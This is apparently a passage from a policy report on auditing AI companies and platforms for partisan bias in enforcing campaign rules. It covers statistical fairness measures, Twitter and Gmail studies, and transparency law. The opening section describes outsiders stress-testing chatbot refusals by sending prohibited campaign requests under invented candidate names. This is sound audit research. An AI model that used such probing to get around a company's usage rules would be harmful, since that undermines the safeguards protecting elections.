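A ban in the middle of a test would harm the research as well as the tester. If the company restricted the account after 100 requests, later refusals might reflect the account's history rather than the party. Alternating requests between the parties would spread this effect more evenly across them, but the tester would still lose the rest of the data.

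Testers can lower the risk by using invented candidates for all prohibited requests and never posting the results. They can also limit each answer to a few sentences, which is usually enough to tell whether the model has refused. This would miss answers in which the model starts to help and then stops helping, so testers should let a small sample run to the end.

These precautions don't oblige a company to tolerate the test. A better solution is a safe harbor, a public promise not to ban or sue testers who follow stated conditions. Many software companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws. For campaign rules, the conditions could limit the number of requests, ban distributing the messages, and require advance notice of the rule under test. The company shouldn't get to see the requests beforehand or approve the findings, because it could then fix only the tested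 examples or suppress an embarrassing result.

A campaign could pose as a tester. Invented names wouldn't prevent this, since the campaign could replace "Reed" with its own candidate's name in seconds. Short answers and a limit on volume would make the trick much less useful. The company could also suspend the protection if it found the answers in a real campaign's emails.

A safe harbor should be open to Republican and Democratic groups on the same terms, because partisan testers have the strongest motive to find errors that hurt their side. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a review that included political conversations. These partnerships can give outsiders better access, but a company that chooses its own reviewers can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it.

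American law gives testers some protection from prosecution. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge concluded that violating a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

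With a company's consent, outsiders could also test penalties. They could open matched accounts for invented Republican and Democratic campaigns, break the same rule from each, and record which ones the company warned or suspended. The staff who decide cases must not know which accounts belong to testers. If the company's true penalty rates were 60% for one party's violators and 40% for the other's, testers would need roughly 100 accounts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Opening that many accounts without permission would look like an attempt to evade enforcement.

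## Measuring partisan disparate impact in enforcement records

Outsiders can test refusals, but only a company, or an auditor with access to its account records, can check whether penalties fall more heavily on one party. The auditor sorts campaign accounts by party and compares the penalty rates. A gap is harder to interpret than to measure, because it can come from the campaigns' conduct, the company's mistakes or the rule itself.

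### What to calculate

Every account either broke the rule or didn't, and the company either penalized it or didn't. With those four counts for each party, the auditor can calculate the following:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Penalty rate | Penalized accounts ÷ all of the party's accounts |
| Ratio of rates | One party's penalty rate ÷ the other's |
| False positive rate | Wrongly penalized accounts ÷ all accounts that followed the rule |
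| False negative rate | Missed violators ÷ all violators |
| Share of correct penalties | Penalized violators ÷ all penalized accounts |

As with flags, a company can have a low false positive rate and still get most of its penalties wrong.

### Two causes of a similar gap

Suppose Party A and Party B have 10,000 campaign accounts each, and a company suspends every account its detector flags. In the first case, 4% of A's accounts and 2% of B's break the rule. For both parties, the detector catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts.

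In the second case, 2% of each party's accounts break the rule, and the detector again catches 80% of them. But it wrongly flags 2% of A's permitted accounts and 1% of B's, perhaps because it treats one of A's slogans as a sign of bulk messaging.

| | Case one, A | Case one, B | Case two, A | Case two, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Violators suspended | 320 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
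| Permitted accounts suspended | 96 | 98 | 196 | 98 |
| All suspensions | 416 | 258 | 356 | 258 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of correct penalties | 77% | 62% | 45% | 62% |

A's campaigns lose their accounts 1.6 times as often as B's in the first case and 1.4 times as often in the second. The first gap comes from A's extra violations, and A's rule-abiding campaigns run the same risk as B's. The second gap consists entirely of 98 rule-abiding campaigns that would have kept their accounts if the detector had worked as well on A's messages as on B's. Someone who saw only the ratios would probably worry more about the first case.

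The company in the second case should fix its detector. In the first case, even a perfect detector would suspend twice as many of A's campaigns.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Even the first case looks unfair by one measure, because 77% of A's suspensions are correct and only 62% of B's are. The gap arises because B has half as many violators to catch and about as many innocent campaigns to flag by mistake. B's supporters could complain that the company suspends their campaigns on weaker evidence, even though it uses the same detector for both parties.

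Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these measures. If p is the share of a party's accounts that break the rule and c is the share of its penalties that are correct, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − false negative rate)

If p differs between the parties, the other three quantities can't all be equal across parties. Suppose the company wanted 77% of B's suspensions to be correct too, while still catching 80% of B's violators. It would have to cut B's false positive rate to about 0.5%, reducing B's wrongful suspensions from 98 to 48. A's innocent campaigns would then be twice as likely as B's to lose their accounts.

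Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, but a score that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's, because 51% of Black defendants in the disputed Florida data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

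Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance in each group.
- Violators should get the same average score in each group.
- Non-violators should also get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal violation rates or the score predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met.

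A company therefore has to decide which measure matters most, and it can't derive the answer mathematically. For campaign rules, the false positive and false negative rates seem the best measures of fairness, because a campaign that follows the rule shouldn't face a higher risk of being penalized because of what others in its party do. The share of correct penalties is still worth tracking. If reviewers learn that flags on A's campaigns are usually right, they may start approving the flags without reading the evidence, and so penalize more of A's innocent campaigns.

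### The four-fifths rule

In employment law, American agencies generally treat a group's hiring rate as a sign of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An auditor could borrow this test, but would have to choose whether to compare the share of accounts each party kept or the share it lost.

In the first worked case, A's campaigns keep 95.84% of their accounts and B's keep 97.42%. A's rate is 98% of B's, so the company passes easily if the auditor compares retention. But B's suspension rate is only 62% of A's, so the company fails if the auditor compares suspensions. In the second case, the ratios are 99% and 72%, so the company again passes on retention and fails on suspensions.

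The answers conflict because penalties are rare. When nearly every campaign keeps its account, even a large gap in suspensions barely changes the share of accounts kept. The company would fail that comparison only if it suspended more than 2,200 of A's campaigns against B's 258. The comparison of suspensions is too sensitive, since two suspensions against one would be enough to fail it. An auditor should report both the ratio and the difference in percentage points, without a pass mark.

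### Estimating how many campaigns break the rule

The company can't learn each party's true violation rate from its list of confirmed violators, because that list contains only the ones it found. An auditor needs a random sample of each party's accounts, including ones that no system ever flagged. Reviewers should judge each account against the written rule without knowing its party or whether the company penalized it. Reviewers who saw only flagged accounts would expect violations and probably find too many.

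An AI company can review the accounts it took no action against, as long as it still has the records. Employers lack this advantage because, as *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) explains, they learn how well a candidate performs only after hiring that person.

Estimating false positive rates takes fairly little work. In both worked cases, nearly all accounts follow the rule, so the auditor already knows roughly how many innocent accounts each party has, and reviewers need to read only the suspended accounts. In the second case, they would find 196 wrongful suspensions for A and 98 for B, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

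Missed violators are much harder to find. B has only 40 of them among the 9,742 accounts the detector did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these accounts would contain about four, so the detector's true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 95%. Reviewing 5,000 accounts would narrow the range to about 75% to 85%, but would take more than 1,600 hours at 20 minutes each.

The auditor can save much of that work by sampling more heavily just below the detector's threshold. If reviewers read half of the accounts there and one in 50 of the rest, each missed violator they find counts as two near the threshold and as 50 elsewhere. This works well if most missed violators score near the threshold. Otherwise the estimate will depend on a few accounts that each count as 50.

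Reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the real violations. If reviewers wrongly judged 1% of innocent accounts to be violators, a sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would produce about ten false violators alongside the four real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent violation. Reviewers who share the detector's bias are a worse problem, because they will confirm its mistakes. Recruiting reviewers from both parties should help, and the auditor can check whether Republican and Democratic reviewers disagree more about one party's accounts than the other's.

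### Outcome tests

An auditor who can't review unflagged accounts could compare how often penalties against each party's campaigns proved correct. Economists call this an outcome test. For example, if a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers do, the bank may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. With penalties, the warning sign is a lower success rate. If suspensions of Party A's campaigns prove correct less often than suspensions of Party B's, the company may be acting against Party A on weaker evidence.

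The outcome test has a well-known flaw called infra-marginality. A double standard shows up in borderline cases, but the test averages over all cases, including the obvious ones. Suppose a company suspends any account that is at least 50% likely to have broken the rule. If most of A's suspended accounts are 95% likely to be violators and most of B's are 60% likely, A's suspensions will prove correct far more often, even though the company used the same threshold for both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this flaw can produce misleading results.

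Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose combining the outcome test with a comparison of how often each group gets the decision. They prove that, under one assumption, at least one of the two must point in the right direction, so an auditor can trust the conclusion when both agree.

Combining the two comparisons distinguishes the worked cases. In the first, A's campaigns lose their accounts more often, which suggests bias against A, but suspensions of B's campaigns are correct less often, which suggests bias against B. The comparisons conflict, so the auditor can't conclude there is a double standard. In the second, A's campaigns lose their accounts more often and suspensions of those campaigns are correct less often, so both comparisons indicate bias against A.

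The assumption is that as the estimated probability of a violation rises, A's share of the accounts with that probability either only rises or only falls. This is roughly true when violators are equally hard to identify in both parties. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

Under campaign rules, one party's violators could easily be harder to identify than another's if the detector handles that party's slogans poorly. An auditor might then report a double standard even though the company used a single threshold. The finding would still be useful, since innocent campaigns would be losing their accounts, but the remedy would be a better detector rather than a stricter threshold.

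### Suspensions of conservatives on Twitter

Researchers have compared conduct with penalties on social media, where both are partly public. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues did so in a Nature study, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarizes. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half who had shared #Trump2020 and half who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. Even this gap would pass a four-fifths test based on the share of accounts not suspended, since 80.4% is 84% of 95.5%.

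The researchers then looked at the news the two groups had shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 news sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of the mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news categories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Since conservatives might distrust the fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

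A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions, so the gap by itself isn't evidence of bias. The study makes a strong case for that limited claim but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. Sharing a link to a low-quality site is not the same as breaking Twitter's rules, and the study didn't estimate how many users on each side were suspended without having broken them. Twitter could have wrongly suspended conservatives at a higher rate and still produced the same totals.

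Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, dealt with biased raters in another way. They used Community Notes, a program in which users of X (formerly Twitter) propose corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Of 19,569 notes that met this standard, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats.

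Partisan pile-ons don't seem to explain this. If Democrats were writing more bad notes about Republicans, those notes should have failed more often, but 10.4% of notes on Republicans' posts met the standard, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. Republicans didn't outnumber Democrats among people posting on X, either. But the study counted only posts that someone had written a note about. Without a random sample of the rest, it can't rule out that users overlooked more of the Democrats' misleading posts.

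These results shouldn't be applied to campaigns' use of AI, because a party whose supporters share more bad links doesn't necessarily send more bulk email.

### The dispute over Gmail's spam filter

Republicans have complained for years that Gmail hides their fundraising emails, and much of the argument has been over a North Carolina State University study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers opened 102 email accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected more than 318,000 emails between July and November 2020. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked more of the Democratic emails as spam (95.8%, against 75.4% of Republican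 ones), as did Yahoo, by 14.2 percentage points.

The researchers then compared similar emails from each side, matching them on features such as length, links and capital letters, and separately on topic. Gmail's gap shrank for some topics but stayed above 40 points. Moving emails from the spam folder to the inbox had a much larger effect. After the researchers did this repeatedly, Gmail marked only about 5% of Republican emails as spam and no Democratic ones. Just reading the emails made almost no difference.

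The main weakness is that the researchers matched the emails but not the senders' reputations. Google says its filter considers signals such as whether users mark an email as spam, and the researchers couldn't see those complaints. If thousands of people had already complained about a campaign, the filter could send that campaign's emails to a new subscriber's spam folder however ordinary the text was.

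But the results for Outlook and Yahoo make it harder to blame the disparity entirely on Republican senders. If they had simply behaved worse than Democrats, all three filters should have caught more of their emails. Either the filters respond to different kinds of bad behavior, or at least one of them misclassified one party's emails more often.

In a complaint to the FEC, Republican committees treated the study as proof, answering the question of whether the filters had an overall political bias with "a resounding 'yes.'" The commission dismissed the complaint. The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent RNC emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that the researchers criticized the RNC's reading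 of their work.

Email volume, rather than partisan bias, could explain the RNC's monthly pattern. Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail marked a larger share of campaign emails as spam in weeks when campaigns sent more of them, and the RNC said the problem occurred at the end of each month, when fundraising deadlines tend to fall. But the RNC also alleged that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more emails than before.

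The courts never decided which explanation was right. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*, the trial judge held in 2023 that federal law protects good-faith efforts to block spam and that the RNC had too little evidence of bad faith. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports that the judge also concluded that California's civil rights law doesn't cover political affiliation. The judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2024, and the RNC lost its appeal in January 2026.

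The argument started again in the summer of 2025, when the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory sent emails that differed only in their donation link. According to the conservative outlet Townhall, the version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the version with an ActBlue link reached the inbox. On August 28, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. MediaPost's *FTC Warns Google Over Allegedly Partisan Spam Filters* quotes the letter as relying on "recent reporting", including a New York Post article, so the letter added no new measurements.

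Critics replied that WinRed's senders behaved more like spammers. They pointed to spam traps, addresses that catch senders who mail people without permission. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* cites the security journalist Brian Krebs's report that emails with WinRed links hit spam traps at about four times the rate of ActBlue emails in late July 2025. Spam Resource's *FTC* (2025) cites another company's traps, which also caught more Republican spam. Traps are good evidence about conduct because they record only what arrives, although a party that sends more email will also have higher raw counts.

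Both sides could be right. Targeted Victory's test is fairly strong evidence that the WinRed link itself triggered the filter, because nothing else in the emails differed. The link could have gotten a bad reputation from emails sent to spam traps. But a careful candidate who used WinRed would in that case have been punished for other senders' behavior, which is a false positive even if Google had no interest in the candidate's party.

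Some of the filtering seems to have been a mistake. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that Google stopped using a popular spam blacklist on September 15, 2025, because it was improperly flagging emails. Barrabi also cites a study in which Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that first-time WinRed donations fell 75% below normal on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo in the 11 weeks before that date. Including an earlier period on Outlook, they estimated a loss of 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first gift by email, so the dollar figure seems less reliable than the estimated drop.

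A convincing answer would require comparing Republican and Democratic senders who had the same complaint rates. Google may now have the data for this. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a program, due to start on September 8, 2026, that lets verified political senders reach Gmail inboxes if users mark no more than 0.3% of a sender's emails as spam over 14 days. Google could report how many senders from each party stayed under the limit and how often their emails still went to spam. But 31 hostile subscribers could push a campaign with 10,000 recipients over the limit.

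### When the rule itself favors a party

None of these measures evaluates the rule itself, so the results in the first worked case would be the same whether A's campaigns behaved worse or the company had based the rule on practices common in those campaigns.

Adjusting for conduct can hide disparate impact. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders avoided minority neighborhoods. An analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighborhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighborhood. Similarly, an auditor who compared only campaigns that send bulk texts might find equal treatment and miss that the company had banned bulk texts but not bulk phone scripts.

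The auditor can test whether another reasonable version of the rule would reduce the disparity by applying it to the same records. Suppose 4% of party A's campaigns and 2% of party B's break a limit of ten versions per message, but 3% of each would break a limit of 1,000 recipients. If both limits prevent about the same amount of harm, the company should have to explain why it chose the one that affects party A more. If the second limit would miss most of the harmful messaging, the company has a good reason to keep the first.

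### Inferring party

The auditor also has to know which party each account serves. Public filings usually show this for registered committees, but volunteers, consultants and small local campaigns are harder to classify. An AI company can't use the methods social media researchers rely on. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, worked from the accounts users followed, but ChatGPT accounts don't follow anyone.

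The method used to classify users' partisanship can change the result a lot. Renault and colleagues classified users with two methods based on their social connections, used a language model when the two disagreed, and kept only users on whom at least two methods agreed. Their ratio of 2.3 fell to 2.1 with one of the connection methods alone and to 1.7 with the other. An auditor should also report results for several methods.

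Random labeling errors make a gap look smaller. If the auditor assigned 10% of each party's accounts to the other party, the ratio in the second worked case would fall from 1.38 to 1.29. Other errors can exaggerate the gap. If the auditor identifies A's accounts by a slogan that also triggers the detector, the comparison will include the A accounts most likely to have been flagged and leave out A's campaigns that don't use the slogan. Labels should therefore come from filings, payment records or donation links where possible, not from the text that the detector scored. The staff who decide cases shouldn't have access to the labels.

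### Small numbers, shared vendors and minor parties

Most companies will probably have far fewer penalties than the worked cases do. Suppose a company suspends 12 of Party A's campaigns and five of Party B's, out of equal numbers of accounts. The ratio is 2.4, but an even-handed company would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The true ratio could plausibly be from 0.9 to 6.8. The auditor can get more cases by combining several elections, as long as the rule stayed the same. Alternatively, the auditor can read all 17 files and compare the reasons for each decision.

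Vendors further reduce the number of separate decisions an auditor can test. If a company closes the account of a firm that serves 40 Republican campaigns, all 40 lose access, but the company made only one decision. The auditor should count the closure once when testing for bias and 40 times when measuring the burden on each party.

Some vendors also serve both parties. In the Gmail study, campaigns from both sent email through Amazon and MailGun. If an AI company closes the account of a vendor with 30 Republican and ten Democratic clients, the auditor can't assign that decision to one party. The auditor should report such vendors separately and still count their clients when measuring the burden.

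Minor parties usually have too few accounts for statistical tests to detect bias against them. If a party has 40 campaign accounts and the company suspends 2.58% of accounts overall, the party should expect about one suspension, and three or more would occur by chance about one time in 12. An auditor can learn more by finding major-party campaigns that did the same things as the suspended minor-party campaigns and checking whether they were suspended too. Grouping all minor parties together would enlarge the sample, but it could hide harsh treatment of Greens if the company was lenient on Libertarians.

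In countries with many parties, comparing every pair takes many tests. Six parties make 15 pairs, so at least one pair will often show a large gap by chance. Comparing each party with all the others combined is simpler and takes six tests. The auditor could also compare the governing coalition with the opposition, since a company that wants to please the government has a reason to favor every party in the coalition. In the United States, a similar comparison within each party could show whether primary challengers lose their accounts more often than the candidates party leaders prefer.

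## What companies would have to publish

The enforcement totals AI companies publish today aren't broken down by party, so an even-handed company and a biased one could report the same figures. To fix this, companies would have to publish more than totals, but they wouldn't have to publish anyone's conversations.

### What companies publish now

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025, so about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, a success rate of 10.6%. The company may have made more mistakes when it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, but the totals don't show which.

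Anthropic's published ban counts cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and they aren't broken down by party. If 200 of the accounts banned in late 2025 belonged to American campaigns, the published numbers would be the same whether all 200 supported one party or 100 supported each.

Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide in 2024, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. The company prohibited all campaigning for most of that year, so either very few campaigns used Claude or Anthropic caught few of those that did. A breakdown by party would have been useful only if it showed a large gap. Even if all 100 actions had involved American campaigns and the two parties had equal numbers of violators, chance alone would produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider about one time in 18.

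OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data, but has no total for banned accounts. OpenAI gives more detail in Europe, where it counts its actions by type of violation, how it detected the violation and the restriction it applied, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But it files warnings under the heading for suspensions, so readers can't tell how harsh the penalties were. The European report also leaves out American users.

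Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, also found that providers across the industry report child abuse material, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other misuse is. Much of the difference probably comes from American law, which requires companies to report the child abuse material they find but not the penalties they impose on campaigns.

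*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed many of the criteria. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. How people use the models after release was among the topics companies disclosed least about. In the 2024 edition, several companies explained for the first time how they enforce their usage policies, but readers can learn little about the results of enforcement from a description of the process.

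Google and Meta have published removal figures for YouTube and Facebook for years. These figures count posts and videos, not how often a campaign using an AI model was refused or penalized. When people download a model such as Meta's Llama and run it themselves, its maker usually can't see violations.

### What a public ad archive made possible

Outsiders can check much more when the material itself is public. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Facebook correctly applied its rules on ads about elections, politics and social issues. Advertisers had to declare such ads, confirm their identity and state who was paying. Facebook took down undeclared ads that it judged to be political.

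From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers collected the active ads of every page that had recently run a political ad, aiming to visit each page daily. They checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had flagged it. In total, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

To estimate how many flags were wrong, three of the researchers labeled a random sample of 300 flagged American ads using Facebook's definition. They judged 55% not to be political and couldn't agree on another 23%. To find missed ads, the researchers identified clearly political advertisers, which had to declare every ad they ran. Any undeclared ad from these advertisers that Facebook hadn't flagged counted as a miss, so nobody had to judge millions of ads one by one.

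| Undeclared ads | Number |
|---|---|
| Political, and Facebook flagged them | 32,487 |
| Not political, but Facebook flagged them | 40,191 |
| Political, but Facebook missed them | 116,963 |

The first two numbers are estimates that apply the American error rate to the whole world. The third is probably too low, because it covers only clearly political advertisers. Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States, but up to 45% in some other countries.

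More than half of Facebook's 72,678 flags on ads were wrong, but the total alone wouldn't have shown this. The number of reversals wouldn't have either, since Facebook later restored only about 1.2% of the ads it had flagged. Anthropic's reversal count could also understate its mistakes, because it received only one appeal for every 28 bans in late 2025.

The audit depended on the archive including ads that Facebook had not flagged as political. Facebook's research interface returned only flagged ads, so the researchers had to collect data from the Ad Library website, which showed all of a page's active ads. Facebook's terms may have prohibited this collection. The archive never included ads that Facebook rejected before they ran, and Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out that political ads Facebook missed disappeared from it.

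AI companies can't create an archive of conversations equivalent to one for political ads. Campaigns show their ads to strangers but expect their chats to stay private. The ChatGPT history of Cole, the invented Democratic candidate, might include donors' names, poll results and attacks that the campaign decided not to use. Removing names wouldn't help much, because Reed, the Republican opponent, would still recognize Cole's strategy. The archive would also have to include unflagged conversations, since those contain the missed violations.

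An archive of the emails and texts that campaigns send would avoid the privacy problem, but it wouldn't show which company's model wrote them or what a model had refused to write. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the company's records without reading everyone's chats.

### From dated rules to a resident auditor

A company could start by publishing a dated history of its rules, with the old and new wording. Outsiders could then check whether it changed a rule during a race, or penalized Cole under wording that wasn't yet in force. OpenAI's help article on campaigning has no such history, but *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan OpenAI filed with Brazil's electoral court, gives July 15, 2026 as the date of the version then in force. OpenAI evidently keeps the dates, so publishing them would take almost no work.

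If a company published the number of penalties it imposed, broken down by rule and type of penalty, outsiders could check whether it enforces its campaign rule at all. If OpenAI reported no penalties for mass messaging in an election year, it probably would have missed or ignored violations by some campaigns. The counts should separate warnings from suspensions and closures, and consumer accounts from developers' accounts. They would show whether the company had become stricter, but not which parties or campaigns it had become stricter toward.

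A register would list each action the company takes against a campaign or political vendor, with the date, the clause applied, a summary of the conduct, the penalty, the result of any appeal and the party the customer served. Campaigns could then check whether the company had treated similar cases the same way. For example, if OpenAI had given a Republican vendor 24 hours to take a chatbot offline, a Democratic vendor that immediately lost its account over a similar one could point to that entry.

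OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) is a partial precedent, since it describes the accounts OpenAI banned and what they did. But those accounts were part of covert foreign operations. A domestic campaign could lose votes over an accusation that turns out to be wrong, so the company should leave out the campaign's name at least until the appeal is over. The register would also cover only the campaigns the company caught. If investigators never looked at one party's campaigns, outsiders would see few entries for that party and might conclude that it had behaved well.

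A company would have to publish error rates by party, taken from blind samples, to support the most important claim, that a campaign following the rules runs the same risk of being wrongly penalized whichever party it supports. It would also have to publish the sample sizes, the margins of error and how it identified each account's party. Readers would still have to trust that the company drew the samples at random and hid the party from reviewers.

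Giving researchers access to usage records would reduce the need to trust a company's published figures. Researchers could work on the company's own secure system, with users' identities removed, and take away only totals. They could repeat the company's calculations with their own party labels or a different reading of an unclear rule. This access would have helped AI Forensics, which couldn't check OpenAI's claims about preventing election misuse without usage data. Researchers could still analyze only the records the company gave them.

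A resident auditor could check whether those records are complete. Working inside the company with access to its systems, the auditor could draw the samples, follow cases while they are open, and ask why nobody investigated a particular vendor. The auditor could also see exemptions and calls from campaigns' lawyers that are never entered in an enforcement database. This is the most revealing option, and the only one likely to uncover a problem before the election. But the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company, so it matters who pays the auditor and who can end the contract.

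The best approach is probably for companies to publish error rates based on samples drawn by an outside auditor. A company that drew its own samples could choose flattering ones, and the public would have to take the auditor's word if the rates weren't published.

### A sample report

A company could publish the following table after an election. All the figures are invented.

| September 1 to November 3 | Republican | Democratic |
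|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Warned | 70 | 80 |
| Suspended or closed | 30 | 40 |
| Penalties appealed | 40 | 42 |
| Penalties reversed | 8 | 9 |
| Penalties that blind reviewers judged wrong, including those reversed | 10 | 36 |
| Unpenalized accounts in the blind sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators found in that sample | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated violators missed (95% range) | 39 (19 to 71) | 49 (23 to 89) |

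Enforcement would look even to a reader who saw only the penalties. The company penalized 2.5% of Republican accounts and 2.4% of Democratic ones, and about a fifth of appeals on each side succeeded.

The blind review found that the company wrongly penalized 36 Democratic campaigns and 10 Republican ones. Among campaigns that followed the rule, Democratic ones were nearly three times as likely to be penalized as Republican ones. A gap this large would rarely happen by chance. The appeals did not reveal this gap because most of the wrongly penalized Democratic campaigns either never appealed or lost.

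The estimates of missed violators are much less certain. The company appears to have missed roughly a third of violators in each party, but the ranges are too wide to show whether it was more lenient toward one side.

The report should also include the version of the rule in force, the number of accounts whose party the company couldn't identify, and separate results for vendors. If another 3,000 accounts had no party label, for example, readers should know that the table might not represent those accounts.

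### What the law requires

American lawmakers could copy two disclosure rules from the European Union's Digital Services Act. When a service that stores users' content suspends an account for breaking its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule, whether software was involved in the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, except small ones, must also send these statements to a public database with personal data removed. A campaign could use its statement to see what to dispute, but outsiders can't use the database to compare parties because it doesn't record party affiliation.

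The act also gives approved researchers access to internal data from very large platforms and search engines, including for research on risks to elections. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to concern risks within the EU, so researchers could compare how a company treats German parties, but probably not how it treats Republicans and Democrats.

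EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Services Act shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the act still applies awkwardly to chatbots. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature and custom versions called GPTs, but cites only the reporting duties that also apply to smaller services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai and mentions action against accounts and the blocking of web addresses in search. A vendor that builds campaign software on either company's model may therefore be missing from these reports.

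The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, is more like Facebook's archive. It requires political ads to carry a label and identify who paid for them, and it requires firms that provide political advertising services to keep records. It covers preparing a message as well as publishing it, so it may apply to an agency that writes ads with Claude. It's less clear whether it applies to a company that sells a general writing tool. The records would show who paid for an ad, but not whether a model refused to write one for the other side.

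Brazil has gone further for chatbots. In July, its Superior Electoral Court, the TSE (2026), issued an ordinance that requires AI services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file election compliance plans. The plans have a public part and a restricted part that only designated court staff can read. If a company puts details of a measure in the restricted part, it must still publish at least what the measure does and a figure for its results. Under the ordinance, a company's own declaration isn't enough to prove compliance, and the court can order a technical audit.

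Companies can still leave a lot out of their public plans. OpenAI withheld the entire table of election risks from its plan and treats the developer interface and business use, the routes campaign vendors are most likely to use, as outside the plan's main scope. OpenAI also argues that duties designed for social networks, including proactive moderation and the ordinance's requirement to address false positives, don't fit ChatGPT's sharing features. X's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers the company's social network and its chatbot, Grok.

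Companies have to report their results to Brazil's electoral court by December 19, 2026. The reports must include the number of proactive moderation measures by category, but they don't have to break anything down by party. The court could have asked for error rates by party while reviewing the companies' compliance plans, because the ordinance lets it demand additional indicators. It may not have the staff to use such powers fully. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans* reports concerns about its capacity to track every plan.

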